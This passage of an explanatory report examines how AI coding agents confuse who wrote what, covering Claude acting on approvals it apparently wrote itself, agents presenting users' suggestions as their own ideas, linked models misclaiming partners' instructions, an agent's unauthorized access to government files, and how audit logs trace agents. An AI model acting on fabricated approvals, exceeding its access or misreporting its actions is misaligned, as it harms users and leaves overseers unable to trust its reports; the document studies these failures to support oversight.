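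In April, Dwyer (2026) collected two similar cases from other users in *Claude mixes up who said what*. In one, Claude wrote the instruction "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI chip) and then attributed it to the user. In the other, the programmer Daniel Janus was using Claude to translate a program into another language. Claude asked whether it should commit its progress, answered its own question and treated the answer as his approval.

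### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives its whole context as one sequence of text, which the surrounding software assembles each time the model runs. Special markers show where each part begins and which role it belongs to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain that the roles carry different authority. A model should respond to text marked as the user's and continue from text marked as its own. It should take a tool's output into account without obeying it.

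The model then extends the sequence a small piece at a time. At the end of its turn it normally produces an end marker, and the software stops and waits for the user. But a language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, so it can also write a plausible reply as the user.

This text is the model's only record of who wrote what. When Dwyer asked about the order to deploy, Claude could only reread the conversation to determine who had written it.

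A model also can't conclude that a person wrote an entry just because it has the user's role. sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 88 Claude Code conversations containing 17,305 entries with that role. A person could plausibly have typed only about 2,300 of them. The other 86.7% were mostly tool results and text that Claude Code had inserted itself. The share will differ for other users, and some of these entries contain further labels that identify them.

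### A wrong label or a wrong reading

Dwyer first thought that a software fault made Claude Code label some of Claude's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why Claude was so confident. If he was right, Claude correctly read a conversation that the software had mislabelled.

This does not explain why those messages were written. Dwyer suspected that the fault was connected to heavier use of sub-agents, and a main agent's instructions to its sub-agents can sound like a user's. But the flight message also expressed pleasure at having solved a captcha, which would be strange to include in such instructions.

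The other explanation is that the model wrote the user's reply itself and later misread who had written it. This is more plausible because Ye and colleagues found that models can judge who is speaking more by a text's style than by its marker. After Dwyer's second article attracted wide attention, readers told him of similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Some had noticed them mainly in conversations near the maximum length the model can handle. Dwyer added these doubts to his article.

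A Cursor user's report supports the same conclusion. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. A block of text appeared in the format of a user's message, with a date, a time and the Chinese for "I choose B", and the agent responded as if the user had sent it. A bug in Claude Code could not have caused this, but Cursor may have a bug of its own. The user also saw repeated messages about continuing an interrupted response, which sound more like text the software would insert.

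The model probably wrote the messages in Dwyer's two cases, because they answer what Claude had just said and do so in a user's voice. Whether the software then gave them the wrong marker is harder to tell. A screenshot of the conversation doesn't show the markers. An investigator would need the model's raw output and the exact text that the software sent to the model in the next call:

| Did the model's raw output contain the message? | Marker on the message in the next call | Most likely fault |
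|---|---|---|
| Yes | The model's | The model wrote the message and misread its source |
| Yes | The user's | The model wrote the message and the software mislabelled it |
| No | The user's | The software inserted the message |

With this record, the investigator could also rerun the model on the same conversation with the message correctly marked. If Claude still attributed the message to Dwyer in most runs, a wrong label could not be the whole explanation. In *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude*, Janus links to transcripts of his sessions, which is more than most users have provided. But a transcript that the software saves or displays may differ from what it sent to the model.

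### Anthropic's partial fixes

Anthropic does not appear to have explained Dwyer's case publicly. In April 2026, it published an account of other problems with Claude Code, including a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its course. That bug doesn't explain the invented messages, but it shows that a fault in how the software assembles a conversation can get past code reviews and tests. Dwyer's first explanation was therefore reasonable.

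Anthropic has since changed how Claude Code marks some of the text that no person wrote. yalindogusahin (2026), a developer who was adapting another program to the change, reports in *fix(llm/messages): normalize Claude Code in-conversation system messages* that Claude Code began sending its own reminders under a separate "system" role in version 2.1.157.

By 9 July, Anthropic had made a more direct fix by changing the notifications that Claude Code sends the model when a background task finishes. They now state explicitly that no human input has occurred. According to the release notes, this is meant to prevent Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Anthropic therefore recognises that a conversation can contain an approval that nobody gave. The wording also fits the second explanation better than the first, although it doesn't rule out a labelling fault elsewhere. The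 fix is limited because it adds a sentence to the conversation and relies on the model to read it correctly.

A change on 4 November went in the other direction. According to Anthropic, text that a "mod" (a kind of add-on) attaches to a prompt now stays in the user's turn. Claude Code previously sent that text as a system message. So the user's turn can still contain words the user did not type.

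### Users' suggestions that become the agent's own ideas

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of presenting a user's idea as their own. Wu, Li and colleagues came across this in September while studying how agents respond to bad advice (*XYEval*, 2026). They took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each. For most of the benchmarks, a model that had seen the correct solution wrote the suggestion, usually as a confident remark beginning with "I think". The tasks and their correct solutions stayed the same, so any fall in score was due to the advice.

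Five models attempted the tasks with and without the suggestions. Scores were lower with the suggestions in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, on a set of command-line tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. When an agent followed bad advice, it had usually accepted the advice as fact without examining it (53.5% to 89.3% of cases, depending on the model).

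Wu and colleagues then looked at authorship in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. A language model extracted every statement in which an agent indicated whose idea something was, and labeled each as first person ("my proposed fix") or third person ("the user suggested"). It then picked out the statements about the misleading suggestion. The researchers applied the same procedure to runs without the suggestion, because an agent might have the same wrong idea unaided. In both models they examined, agents claimed the idea in the first person more than twice as often when the user had suggested it.

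In one run, the user blamed a bug on the way a login form cleaned its input and named the function to change. Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, without mentioning the user, that it had "initially" thought the bug was a data cleaning problem and that changing that function would fix it.

This is weaker evidence of confusion than Dwyer's cases. An agent that finds a suggestion convincing can reasonably write "I thought", and since the suggestions began with "I think", some of the agents may have copied the phrasing. The researchers also did not ask the agents where the idea had come from. But the wording could mislead an investigation in the same way. Suppose the employee in the invented session had wrongly told the planner that the whole data folder was obsolete. If the planner had later written "I concluded that the folder was obsolete", anyone who read that line without checking the employee's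 original message would have blamed the planner for the employee's mistake.

### What an agent's account is worth

An agent's statement about who wrote a message can direct an investigator to the right part of a long conversation, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the message. The agent bases its answer on the same text that may have misled it, so asking again adds very little. Asking another copy of the model to read the conversation isn't much better, because the copy may misread it in the same way. Claude's confident tone wasn't a reliable sign that it was right, either.

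An agent's admission deserves similar caution. If a user insists, "You wrote that, not me", and the agent agrees, it may only be accepting a confident claim, as the agents in XYEval often did. An agent's view of whether its own action was reasonable is also suspect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own.

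The best evidence of whether Dwyer ordered the deployment would be a record of what he typed, made by the software before the text reached the model. The agent must not be able to alter that record, which is one argument for storing it independently. Anthropic's July release also added a rule against tampering with session transcript files. The rule applies in auto mode, where automatic checks replace many permission prompts.

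Mistakes about authorship matter more when a conversation includes other agents. The message in Dwyer's conversation had two obvious possible authors, and he knew that he hadn't written it. A main agent with dozens of sub-agents also receives their final messages and notifications about their tasks. It can also receive messages from other Claude Code sessions, as Anthropic describes in its notes for early August 2026. Because there are only a few roles, messages from different agents can end up with the same marker. Style is little help in telling them apart, because copies of one model write alike.

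A misreading can also spread to other agents. In the invented session, the coder might have reported that an old folder "can go". If the planner mistook this for the employee's decision, it could tell the tester that the employee had approved the deletion. The tester sees only the planner's brief, so it could not check this. If it then deleted the folder, the delegation chain would appear to start with the employee's approval. An investigator could still find the coder's original sentence and correct the chain. This may be harder when models are linked through their internal memory and confuse each other's instructions there.

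Software can limit the damage by checking for human input itself. In Claude's desktop app, for example, a coding session can send only a limited number of messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type again. Anthropic raised this limit from 10 to 20 on 9 November. A message that the model mistakes for the user's should not reset the count, as long as the software accepts only what the user typed as human input.

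## Two linked models that confused each other's instructions

When agents exchange text, a marker at least shows where each message starts and which role it belongs to. Some experimental systems instead let one model read another's internal memory directly. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested whether a model linked this way can still tell its own instructions from its partner's, and found that it could not with the most direct form of the link.

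### How one model reads another's memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and the values carry the information it takes from them. In an example from Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, the model adds "fast" to "Time flies". The keys and values for "Time" and "flies" don't change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache rather than computing them again. The cache works as its memory of the text so far.

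Raschka notes that companies that run models sometimes reuse a cache for a second request, but only when both requests begin with identical text. The model would have computed the same numbers anyway, so reusing them adds nothing foreign to its memory. A fork in Claude Code starts with the main agent's whole conversation, so it could safely reuse a cache this way.

Cache sharing between agents goes further, because the receiving model gets a cache computed from text it has never read. The main attraction is speed. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of such methods, explains that with a text message, the sender has to write it token by token and the receiver has to process it again. A short message may also omit doubts and alternatives that the sender considered. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, present LatentMAS, in which agents pass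 on caches and only the last one writes an answer. They report that it ran at least four times as fast as agents exchanging text and was up to 14.6% more accurate. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), which converts one model's cache for use by a different model, reports a 2.5-fold speed-up.

Better scores do not prove that the receiver learned anything from the sender. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the sender's cache in LatentMAS with one from an unrelated question. On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could often find the answer alone, the swap changed the accuracy of Qwen3 models by less than 2.8 percentage points. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) also conclude that overall accuracy does not show what a cache contributes.

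The result was very different when only the sender had the necessary fact. Qwen3-8B then answered every question correctly with the right cache and about a quarter of them with a cache that lacked the fact. LatentMAS can therefore deliver private information. Cheng and colleagues found that *KVComm* (2025), which shares selected layers of the cache, delivered it only partially, and they detected no delivery by Cache-to-Cache. These tests do not show whether the receiver can identify which agent the information came from.

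### Two private cards

In each of Xu's 600 episodes, two copies of one model had to choose among four delivery plans. Each copy read a private card with its name, a priority and a code word. In one episode, a copy called Lambda had the priority "fastest delivery", and a copy called Theta had "highest reliability". Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on packages sent on Thursdays. Both cards also gave the priority of Robin, a colleague who took no part, so that Xu could recognise answers that belonged to neither copy.

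Lambda, the partner, read its card and wrote a one-sentence note choosing a plan. Xu then held Lambda's cache fixed. Theta, the receiver, read its own card and wrote its own note before the link opened. It could read Lambda's cache only while writing a short reflection and answering multiple-choice questions. Xu ran the same episodes with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and always linked copies of the same model.

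The link works inside the model's attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens. Each lookup mixes what the receiver would have read from its own cache with what it would have read from the partner's:

output = own + β × (partner − own), where β = wZₚ / (Zₒ + wZₚ)

Zₒ and Zₚ measure how strongly the current token matches the receiver's cache and the partner's cache, respectively. Xu sets the weight w on the partner's cache. At w = 0 there is no link. At w = 1 the two caches count equally, as if they were joined, and at w = 2 the partner's cache counts double.

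### Whose priority was it?

At equal weight, each model gave its partner's surcharge every time. Xu then asked, "At the start of this task, which priority were you assigned?" Qwen named its partner's priority in 49.3% of its answers and Llama in 49.1%. Xu calls this misclaiming, and it never happened when the models weren't linked.

| How the partner's information arrived | Misclaimed by Qwen | Misclaimed by Llama |
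|---|---|---|
| No link | 0% | 0% |
| Cache at the same positions as the receiver's own | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Same, at double weight | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Cache in front of the receiver's own | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Same, at double weight | 36.3% | 72.4% |
| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |
| Signed text message | 0% | 0% |

One would expect a rate of about half from a receiver that ignored ownership completely, because each priority belonged to the receiver in as many episodes as to the partner. The content of a priority affected the answers more than its ownership did. For example, Qwen rejected "lowest cost" in 78% to 90% of answers, whichever copy held it.

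A missing name does not explain the confusion, because Lambda's card already named Lambda. Xu also rewrote the partner's card in the third person ("Participant Lambda was assigned…"). In a separate set of episodes, Qwen wrongly claimed the priority on the rewritten card as its own in 47.8% of answers, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary card.

The receiver could also revise its account of what it had done. In one double-weight run, Theta chose Plan Oak for its reliability before the link opened. After it opened, Theta wrote that it had chosen Plan Sage because speed mattered most, and gave Lambda's code word as its own.

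Xu suspected that token positions caused the misclaiming. A key encodes a token's position in the text but not who wrote it, and in the main experiment the two cards occupied the same positions. Some published systems use this layout, while LatentMAS and KVComm place the sender's cache before the receiver's text. When Xu also placed the sender's cache first, leaving the wording of the partner's card unchanged, misclaiming nearly disappeared in Qwen but barely fell in Llama. Both models still gave the surcharge in every answer.

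After the move, Llama still often misreported which priority it had been given, even while saying that it was using its own. When Xu asked which priority it was using "right now", Llama named its partner's in only 5.8% of answers, down from 49.5% before the move. An investigator would need to ask both which priority Llama had been given and which it was using, and would still need the original card to know which answer was wrong.

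### A false alarm from the receiver's own memory

If the receiver could detect that foreign material had entered its memory, it could at least warn the user. Xu asked the receiver whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own. At double weight, Qwen answered yes 1.1% of the time without the link and 96.1% of the time with it, which looks like excellent detection.

The control experiment shows otherwise. Xu gave the partner the receiver's own card, so the linked cache was a copy of the receiver's memory and contained nothing foreign. The correct answer was no, but Qwen still answered yes 93.9% of the time. Llama said yes less often, but its rate also changed little, from 39.2% with the partner's memory to 30.8% with the copy. At best, a yes shows that something is linked. If a company used it as an alarm for foreign instructions, the alarm would go off almost as often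 for harmless copies.

### Does content arrive without ownership?

Xu concludes that shared caches deliver content but not information about whose content it is. If the receiver distinguished its own priority from its partner's, it would name the partner's priority more often when asked about the partner than when asked about itself. With the cards at the same positions, both models did the opposite. Qwen named the partner's priority in 17.3% of answers about the partner and 49.3% of answers about itself, and Llama did so in 41.0% and 49.1%. This strongly supports Xu's conclusion for that layout.

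The conclusion needs qualifying for Qwen when the partner's cache comes first. Qwen then named the partner's priority in 12.8% of answers about the partner and 5.0% of answers about itself, a difference that is at least in the right direction. But it usually gave Robin's priority as the partner's, which was also its most common answer without any link. Qwen mostly kept its own assignment but rarely reported its partner's correctly. This is still a useful improvement, because an agent can do its job without being able to report another agent's instructions.

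The perfect result for the surcharge also overstates how reliably content is delivered. The receiver's card had no surcharge of its own, so nothing competed with the partner's. When Xu put different surcharges on the two cards, both models gave the partner's amount in about half of their answers, so they confused facts as well as instructions. Moving the cache in front then reduced Qwen's misclaiming from 53.8% to 7.5%, but its use of the partner's surcharge fell only from 50.4% to 42.2%.

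Another experiment found similar confusion when agents shared only a document. In *LatentRemedy*, Chen, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents conflicting tasks and let one reuse the other's cache of the document. The receiver still had its own instruction, but the cache carried traces of the other agent's. In a bargaining task, the receiver sometimes mistook the other agent's share for its own and so chose the wrong deal. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 100% to 79.09%, and repeating its instruction after the cache raised accuracy to 99.09%.

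In that comparison, the model could reason before answering, whereas Xu's method prevented this by taking whichever option number the model rated most likely. Xu's misclaiming rates might therefore be lower for a model that first thinks the question through. Reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, though. Chen and colleagues found that when the larger Qwen3-8B reasoned, it lost no accuracy on the bargaining task, but its accuracy on a broader set of conflicting tasks fell from 65.93% to 44.91%.

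### From small models to deployed agents

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are far smaller than the models behind current coding agents, and they responded so differently to the move that it is hard to predict how a larger model would respond. Xu also used one family of invented tasks and a purpose-built link, although the link's two layouts match those of published systems.

Misclaiming concerns what the receiver says, and an agent could misreport its assignment and still carry it out, as Llama's answers about its current priority suggest. There is some evidence that actions can change too. In *LACO*, Chen, Wu and Lee (2026) linked the driving models of two simulated cars and found that one car could brake in a clear lane for a hazard that only the other could see. When the cars shared only the first tenth of the model's layers, one car's driving score rose from 32.46 to 35.48 out of 100. The score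 measures driving in general, so it does not show how often the cars confused their viewpoints.

Links of this kind are probably rare outside research because they require access to the internals of both models, and usually two copies of the same model or closely related ones. Claude Code's agents exchange text, so cache sharing probably doesn't explain the mistakes about authorship that Dwyer collected. However, Liu considers these links most useful when agents work closely together, run on the same model, and exchange messages that the user does not need to see. Many sub-agents in a single session meet these conditions, so a company that runs its own models could have good reason to adopt such links.

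### What signed messages achieve

For comparison, Xu had the partner write a short reflection on its decision and added this text, signed with the partner's name, after the receiver's card. The receiver never claimed the partner's priority as its own. It correctly attributed the priority to the partner in 95.2% of answers in Qwen and 86.6% in Llama.

The signature alone does not explain why misclaims were rare, since even the unsigned message led to few of them. The message also differed from the cache in being shorter, arriving as text and having its own place after the card. But when the message was unsigned, the receiver named the partner's priority as the one it was currently using in about two of every five answers, so an anonymous message can still influence an agent that remembers its own assignment.

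Text does not prevent every confusion of this kind either. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate as customers and sellers. The agents slipped into the other side's role in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 11.5%. The signature in Xu's experiment was also only a name in the text, which any agent could have written.

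Text messages also make attribution easier because they leave a transcript that an investigator can read later, which a shared cache does not. The software can record which cache it gave to which agent and when, and Xu recommends tracking the source outside the model for this reason. But this record identifies only the sender, not what the receiver took from the cache. To find that out, an investigator could rerun the receiver without the cache, or with a different one, and see whether it still takes the same action. This is possible only if someone saved the receiver's context and the original cache.

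It may also help to disconnect an agent before questioning it. When Xu closed the link after the reflection but before the questions, Qwen's misclaiming at double weight fell from 97.1% to 1.3%. Suppose the coder in the invented session had read the tester's cache and deleted the customer data because the tester's brief said to clear old files. While still linked, the coder might say that the planner gave it that instruction. Once disconnected, it would be more likely to report its own brief correctly. The planner's written brief to the coder would still be better evidence than either answer.

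## What products show the user and write to the log

The planner's brief is good evidence only if some program kept a copy. Several products now record what agents do, and what each can record depends largely on where it runs. Claude Code records from inside the program that runs the agents. Coder, which sells software for managing development environments, offers a gateway between the agents and the company that runs the model. GitLab, which hosts code, and Datadog, which monitors computer systems, mainly record what happens on their own platforms.

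### The deletion as four products would record it

A company can export Claude Code's activity to its own logging system, but has to turn this on first. When a tool finishes, Claude Code logs a `claude_code.tool_result` event. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the event's fields, which include the session (`session.id`), the signed-in user (`user.email`), the prompt that led to the work (`prompt.id`) and the individual tool call (`tool_use_id`). None of the listed fields identifies a sub-agent. In the invented session, the coder's deletion and the tester's clean-up would have the same user, session and prompt.

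Traces close this gap, but they are a separate beta feature and off by default. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation. The span for a tool call has an `agent_id` for the sub-agent that made the call and a `parent_agent_id` for the agent that started that sub-agent. The main agent has no `agent_id`, and its direct sub-agents have no `parent_agent_id`. So the planner's spans would have neither field, and the coder and tester would each have their own `agent_id`. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent's spans are also nested under the tool call that started it, so the delegation chain appears as one trace. An investigator could see that the coder ran the deletion and that the planner had started the coder.

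The brief is harder to recover. It is an argument of the tool call that starts a sub-agent, and Claude Code logs arguments only if the company sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. Even then, it truncates any value longer than 512 characters. The planner's mistake was an omission, so if the log contains only the start of a long brief, nobody can tell whether the planner left out the exception for customer data or the log cut it off. Another setting, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, can save every request to the model in full. Claude Code also keeps session transcripts on the developer's machine and deletes them after 30 days by default.

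GitLab's audit events identify the agent and the person separately. Its agents normally run under a "composite identity", a token that belongs to a service account (an account for software, not a person) but also contains the user's ID. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the `author_id` of an event under this identity is the service account, and `human_author_id`, `human_author_name` and `human_author_username` identify the person who started the session. *Record human author on AI audit events under composite identity*, a change from July 2026, explains that these events previously named only the human, not the service account.

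However, GitLab creates one service account for each flow (a predefined agent workflow). If the planner, the coder and the tester belonged to one flow, all three would have the same `author_id`. The session's events could still help tell them apart. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists separate types for a user's input (`ai_user_input_received`), text sent to the model (`ai_llm_input_sent`) and a tool call (`ai_tool_invoked`), but an investigator would have to work out from the events' contents which agent each one involved.

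Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains that an event records the agent's details in `@usr.*`, those of the user who delegated the work in `@delegator.*`, and either `interactive` or `autonomous` in `@evt.actor.mode`. A search for a person's ID in `@usr.id` alone therefore misses everything an agent did for them. Interactive mode means a user was present and approved the action, and autonomous mode means no user was involved. Neither definition fits the invented session well, because the employee asked for the work but never approved the deletion.

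This scheme covers only Datadog's own agents. Its log doesn't distinguish other companies' agents from ordinary use of a key or token. If the storage service in the example kept its log this way, the deletion would still look like the employee's. The exception is that Datadog uses `is_mcp_call` to mark actions taken through its server for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

Coder's *Audit AI sessions* describes a gateway that groups requests into threads, each of which starts with a human prompt and includes the tool calls that follow. Threads with the same key, which the coding agent supplies, form a session. Coder acknowledges that it cannot say with certainty whether a person or an agent initiated a request, because the user's role doesn't prove that a person wrote the message. If the planner's brief reached the coder agent in the user's role, the gateway might display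 it as the probable human prompt, and the employee would seem to have called the whole data folder obsolete.

Coder stores the last user prompt, the tool calls and any available reasoning, but not the tools' results. It also discards the model's ordinary text, on the grounds that text alone can't affect outside systems. That makes sense for a single agent but less so for several, because a coding agent's final message is ordinary text that a planning agent may act on.

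The table assumes that the company has turned on the options for storing prompts and tool details:

| Record | Which agent deleted the folder? | Which agent assigned the work? | Which prompt began it? | What did the service see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab's AI audit events | Only the flow's shared account | Only by inference from the contents | Yes, for most flows | Some requests, in a separate event |
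| Datadog's log | No, it looks like the employee | No | No | The action, under the employee's account |
| Coder's gateway | Only by inference from the tool calls | Only by inference from the tool calls | A probable prompt | Little, as it doesn't store results |
| Claude Code's events | No | Only by inference, from a shortened brief | Yes | Whether the call succeeded |
| Claude Code's traces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often the reply the agent received |

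Only the traces identify the coder directly, and they don't contain the storage service's own record. Claude Code can help connect the two. When tracing is on, it can attach an identifier called `traceparent` to its requests to MCP servers and make the same identifier available to shell commands. If the storage service logged that identifier, an investigator could match its one line about the deletion to the coder's tool call. For deletions made through a command-line program, the program would also have to pass the identifier to the service. The identifier is unsigned, so it would not stop anyone from forging a record.

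### Gaps that recur

Shared service accounts are the most common gap. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for its own developers, warns that if two features share an account, the same user might appear to create a merge request (a proposed change to a project) and review it. In the invented session, a shared account would make the coder seem to have tested its own work. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access* reports that, in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 36% of organisations gave an agent its own identity and 12% were unsure how their agents' identities appeared.

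When an agent runs on the user's own token, GitLab lists the human as the event's author and leaves out the `human_author_*` fields. Claude Code's events normally name only the developer. If the developer connects with a direct API key, the events omit the developer and give only the session and a random number for the installation. In Claude Tag, which lets people call on Claude in a Slack channel, Claude works under one identity for the whole organisation, so Anthropic advises against using the `user.*` fields to find out who asked for the work.

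Sub-agents also inherit identifiers that describe the whole session. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, from the developers of AI software for Drupal, a system for building websites, mentions one such tag. It is the same on calls by the parent agent and its sub-agents, so it helps an investigator collect the right records but doesn't show which agent made each call. Claude Code's `prompt.id` could also link the deletion to the wrong prompt if the employee typed something else while the coder was working in the background, because each ID covers everything until the next prompt. And the prompt may not have come from a person, because Claude Code also logs a `user_prompt` event on turns that it starts itself.

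Finally, coverage is incomplete even within one company's products. Datadog tracks most actions of its incident-response agent, only some actions of its chat agent, and none by agents that customers build with its Agent Builder. GitLab's *Composite identity* says the scheme doesn't apply to its agentic chat. GitLab's separate events for agent requests cover REST requests, but not GraphQL requests or git operations such as copying a repository. Finding no agent activity in a search is therefore weak evidence that no agent acted.

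### What OpenTelemetry's conventions add

These products use different names for similar things, which makes it hard to follow an action from one product to another. OpenTelemetry, the open standard that Claude Code uses to export its records, is developing common names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has "Development" status, so the names may change.

The conventions define spans for creating an agent, running an agent (`invoke_agent`), running a workflow and executing a tool. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that version 1.41 distinguishes calls to a remote agent from calls to agents that run inside the same program, as the coder and the tester would. Standard fields record the agent's identifier, name and version (`gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version`) and the conversation's identifier (`gen_ai.conversation.id`).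 If every product used these fields, the same search would find the coder in each product's logs.

TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* objects that these fields suit a developer better than an auditor, because they record which software ran but not who authorised it to act, under what limits, or whether it stayed within them. This seems right. Two copies of the same coder might even share an agent ID, although each would have its own span. Nested spans show which agent called which, and this is often enough to trace a faulty brief, but they don't show whether the planner had permission to order a deletion.

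Adoption of the standard names is also partial. Claude Code uses them for the model and the tool call, but it lists its sub-agent field only as `agent_id`, so software that looks for `gen_ai.agent.id` would miss it.

### What a person supervising agents sees

Claude Code's agent view, which is still a research preview, lists a user's background sessions under headings such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". Each row shows the session's name, age and a one-line summary. While a session is working, this summary is based on the session's own recent output and changes at most every 15 seconds. A small model writes a new summary at the end of each turn, and every few minutes during a long turn.

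According to Anthropic, sub-agents don't get their own rows. The employee in the invented session would have seen one row for the planner, the coder and the tester, perhaps with a summary that Claude was removing obsolete data. The row would then have moved to "Completed", which also contains failed and stopped sessions. The user can open the full conversation, and the list works well for its main purpose of showing which session needs attention, but it isn't much help in identifying which agent did something. The summary is also a model's short account of a session, so it deserves the same caution as an agent's account of its own actions.

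Datadog displays the split between person and agent more clearly. It labels an event "Co-authored by user + agent" and shows the agent's name and picture, so people can see that an agent was involved without opening the event. For merge requests, GitLab lists the human as the author even though the service account created the change. It does this because many companies don't allow people to approve their own work, and if the service account were the author, the person who prompted the agent could approve the result. For commits that an agent pushes directly at a person's request, GitLab uses git's existing fields to name the service account as the author and the human as the committer. These fields record both who made the change and who is accountable for it, but they don't identify which of several agents wrote the code.

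### How people assign blame

Little research examines how people blame several agents at once. The closest experiment is Parakh and Feigh (2026), *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. It analysed data from 26 people who each played six games of a naval battle, with each game lasting up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. The player made the decision and saw the final score only at the end.

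The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them early and together. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defensive strategy unchanged. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that people corrected the attack advice when the defence advice was at fault.

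That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The researchers inferred blame from changes in play rather than asking players which adviser was at fault. Delaying the attack also keeps aircraft in reserve for defence, so it was not an absurd response. The analysis combines several games from each of a few players, which may make the result look more certain than it is. Still, a user who sees only the final result of a session has a similar problem, usually with more agents and less information about each.

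Other studies compare a person with one AI system. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave participants written scenarios about hacking and swapped the roles of the human and the AI. When the AI had medium autonomy, participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever did the hacking. If people judge a group of agents the same way, they would blame the coder for the deleted folder and overlook the planner.

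It is less clear whether people blame machines more than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites conflicting results on shared driving. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers had made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. The paper's own study asks mock jurors to divide fault and compares their answers when the AI can and cannot receive a share. The comparison matters because someone else has to pay if the AI can't.

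Parakh and Feigh also mention earlier research in which people tended to share the credit for good results but blame a single party for bad ones, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. This would be a poor habit when several parties contributed to a bad result. None of these experiments gave people a coding session with sub-agents, so we don't know whether an agent ID or a diagram of the delegation chain would improve their judgements.

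### The cost of fuller records

The simplest remedy would be to record everything, but the volume grows quickly because each request to a model, saved in full, repeats the earlier messages in the conversation. If a session makes 100 requests and each adds 2 KB of text, the conversation reaches 200 KB, but the saved requests total about 10 MB. Dozens of sub-agents would each add their own requests to that total. Coder doesn't store tool results, partly because they can be very large, and Claude Code cuts most long content at 60 KB by default.

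Fuller records also expose more sensitive data, which is a good reason to leave content out by default. Anthropic warns that tool arguments may contain sensitive values and that tool output can include the raw contents of files. A shell command may contain a password, and Claude Code logs the full command once tool details are turned on. If the coder had opened some of the customer files before deleting them, the log might hold the only remaining copy, in a place where more people could read it.

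Leaving information out of the log can also cause problems. GitLab's *DAP Flow Session Traceability & Audit Trail for Enterprise Compliance*, a request for better records by an employee or contributor, lists a large European bank, worth $3.5 million a year in revenue, that would not adopt GitLab's agents without better governance of their changes. The proposal would keep session data for a year by default and remove personal data and secrets from prompts and reasoning before storing them. This removal can also destroy evidence, for example if a filter hides the name of a deleted folder because it includes a customer's name.

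*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) suggests matching the detail in the log to the risk, which is a sensible compromise. An agent that summarises public documents needs a less detailed log than one that can change records or move money. How long the company keeps the data also matters. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The agency responsible for the portal heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later, by which time transcripts kept for only 30 days would have been gone.

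Identifiers for the agent, its parent and the tool call take up little space and reveal little, so a company could keep them for years and delete the text sooner. But the planner's faulty brief is part of that text. Without it, the company could still prove that the coder had deleted the folder, but not that the planner had told it to.

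## A proposed internet standard for agent audit records

The storage service's log entry for the deletion names only the employee because the token contains no other name. A standard from 2020 allows a token to name the agent as well. If the storage service copied both names into its log, an investigator could identify the coding agent even without its own traces. A newer proposal would add a common format for the records that users, agents and services keep, so that people outside the company could check them too.

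### One token with two names

Many such tokens come from OAuth, the standard that lets an application open a user's calendar without learning the user's password. OAuth has been around for nearly two decades (Flanagan 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). An authorization server issues and signs the token, and the service that receives it reads its claims, which are named fields. RFC 8693, the standard for exchanging tokens, uses two claims. The subject claim, `sub`, identifies the person whose rights the token carries, and the actor claim, `act`, identifies the program using those rights.

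Suppose the planner in the invented session has a credential of its own. It sends the authorization server two tokens, the employee's as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. The server checks both and issues a new token with the employee as subject and the planner as actor. When the planner starts the coder, the coder makes the same kind of request, using the planner's new token and its own credential. The coder's token could then look like this:

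```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://storage.employer.example",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "scope": "files.read files.delete",
  "exp": 1796428800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "coder-1",
    "act": {
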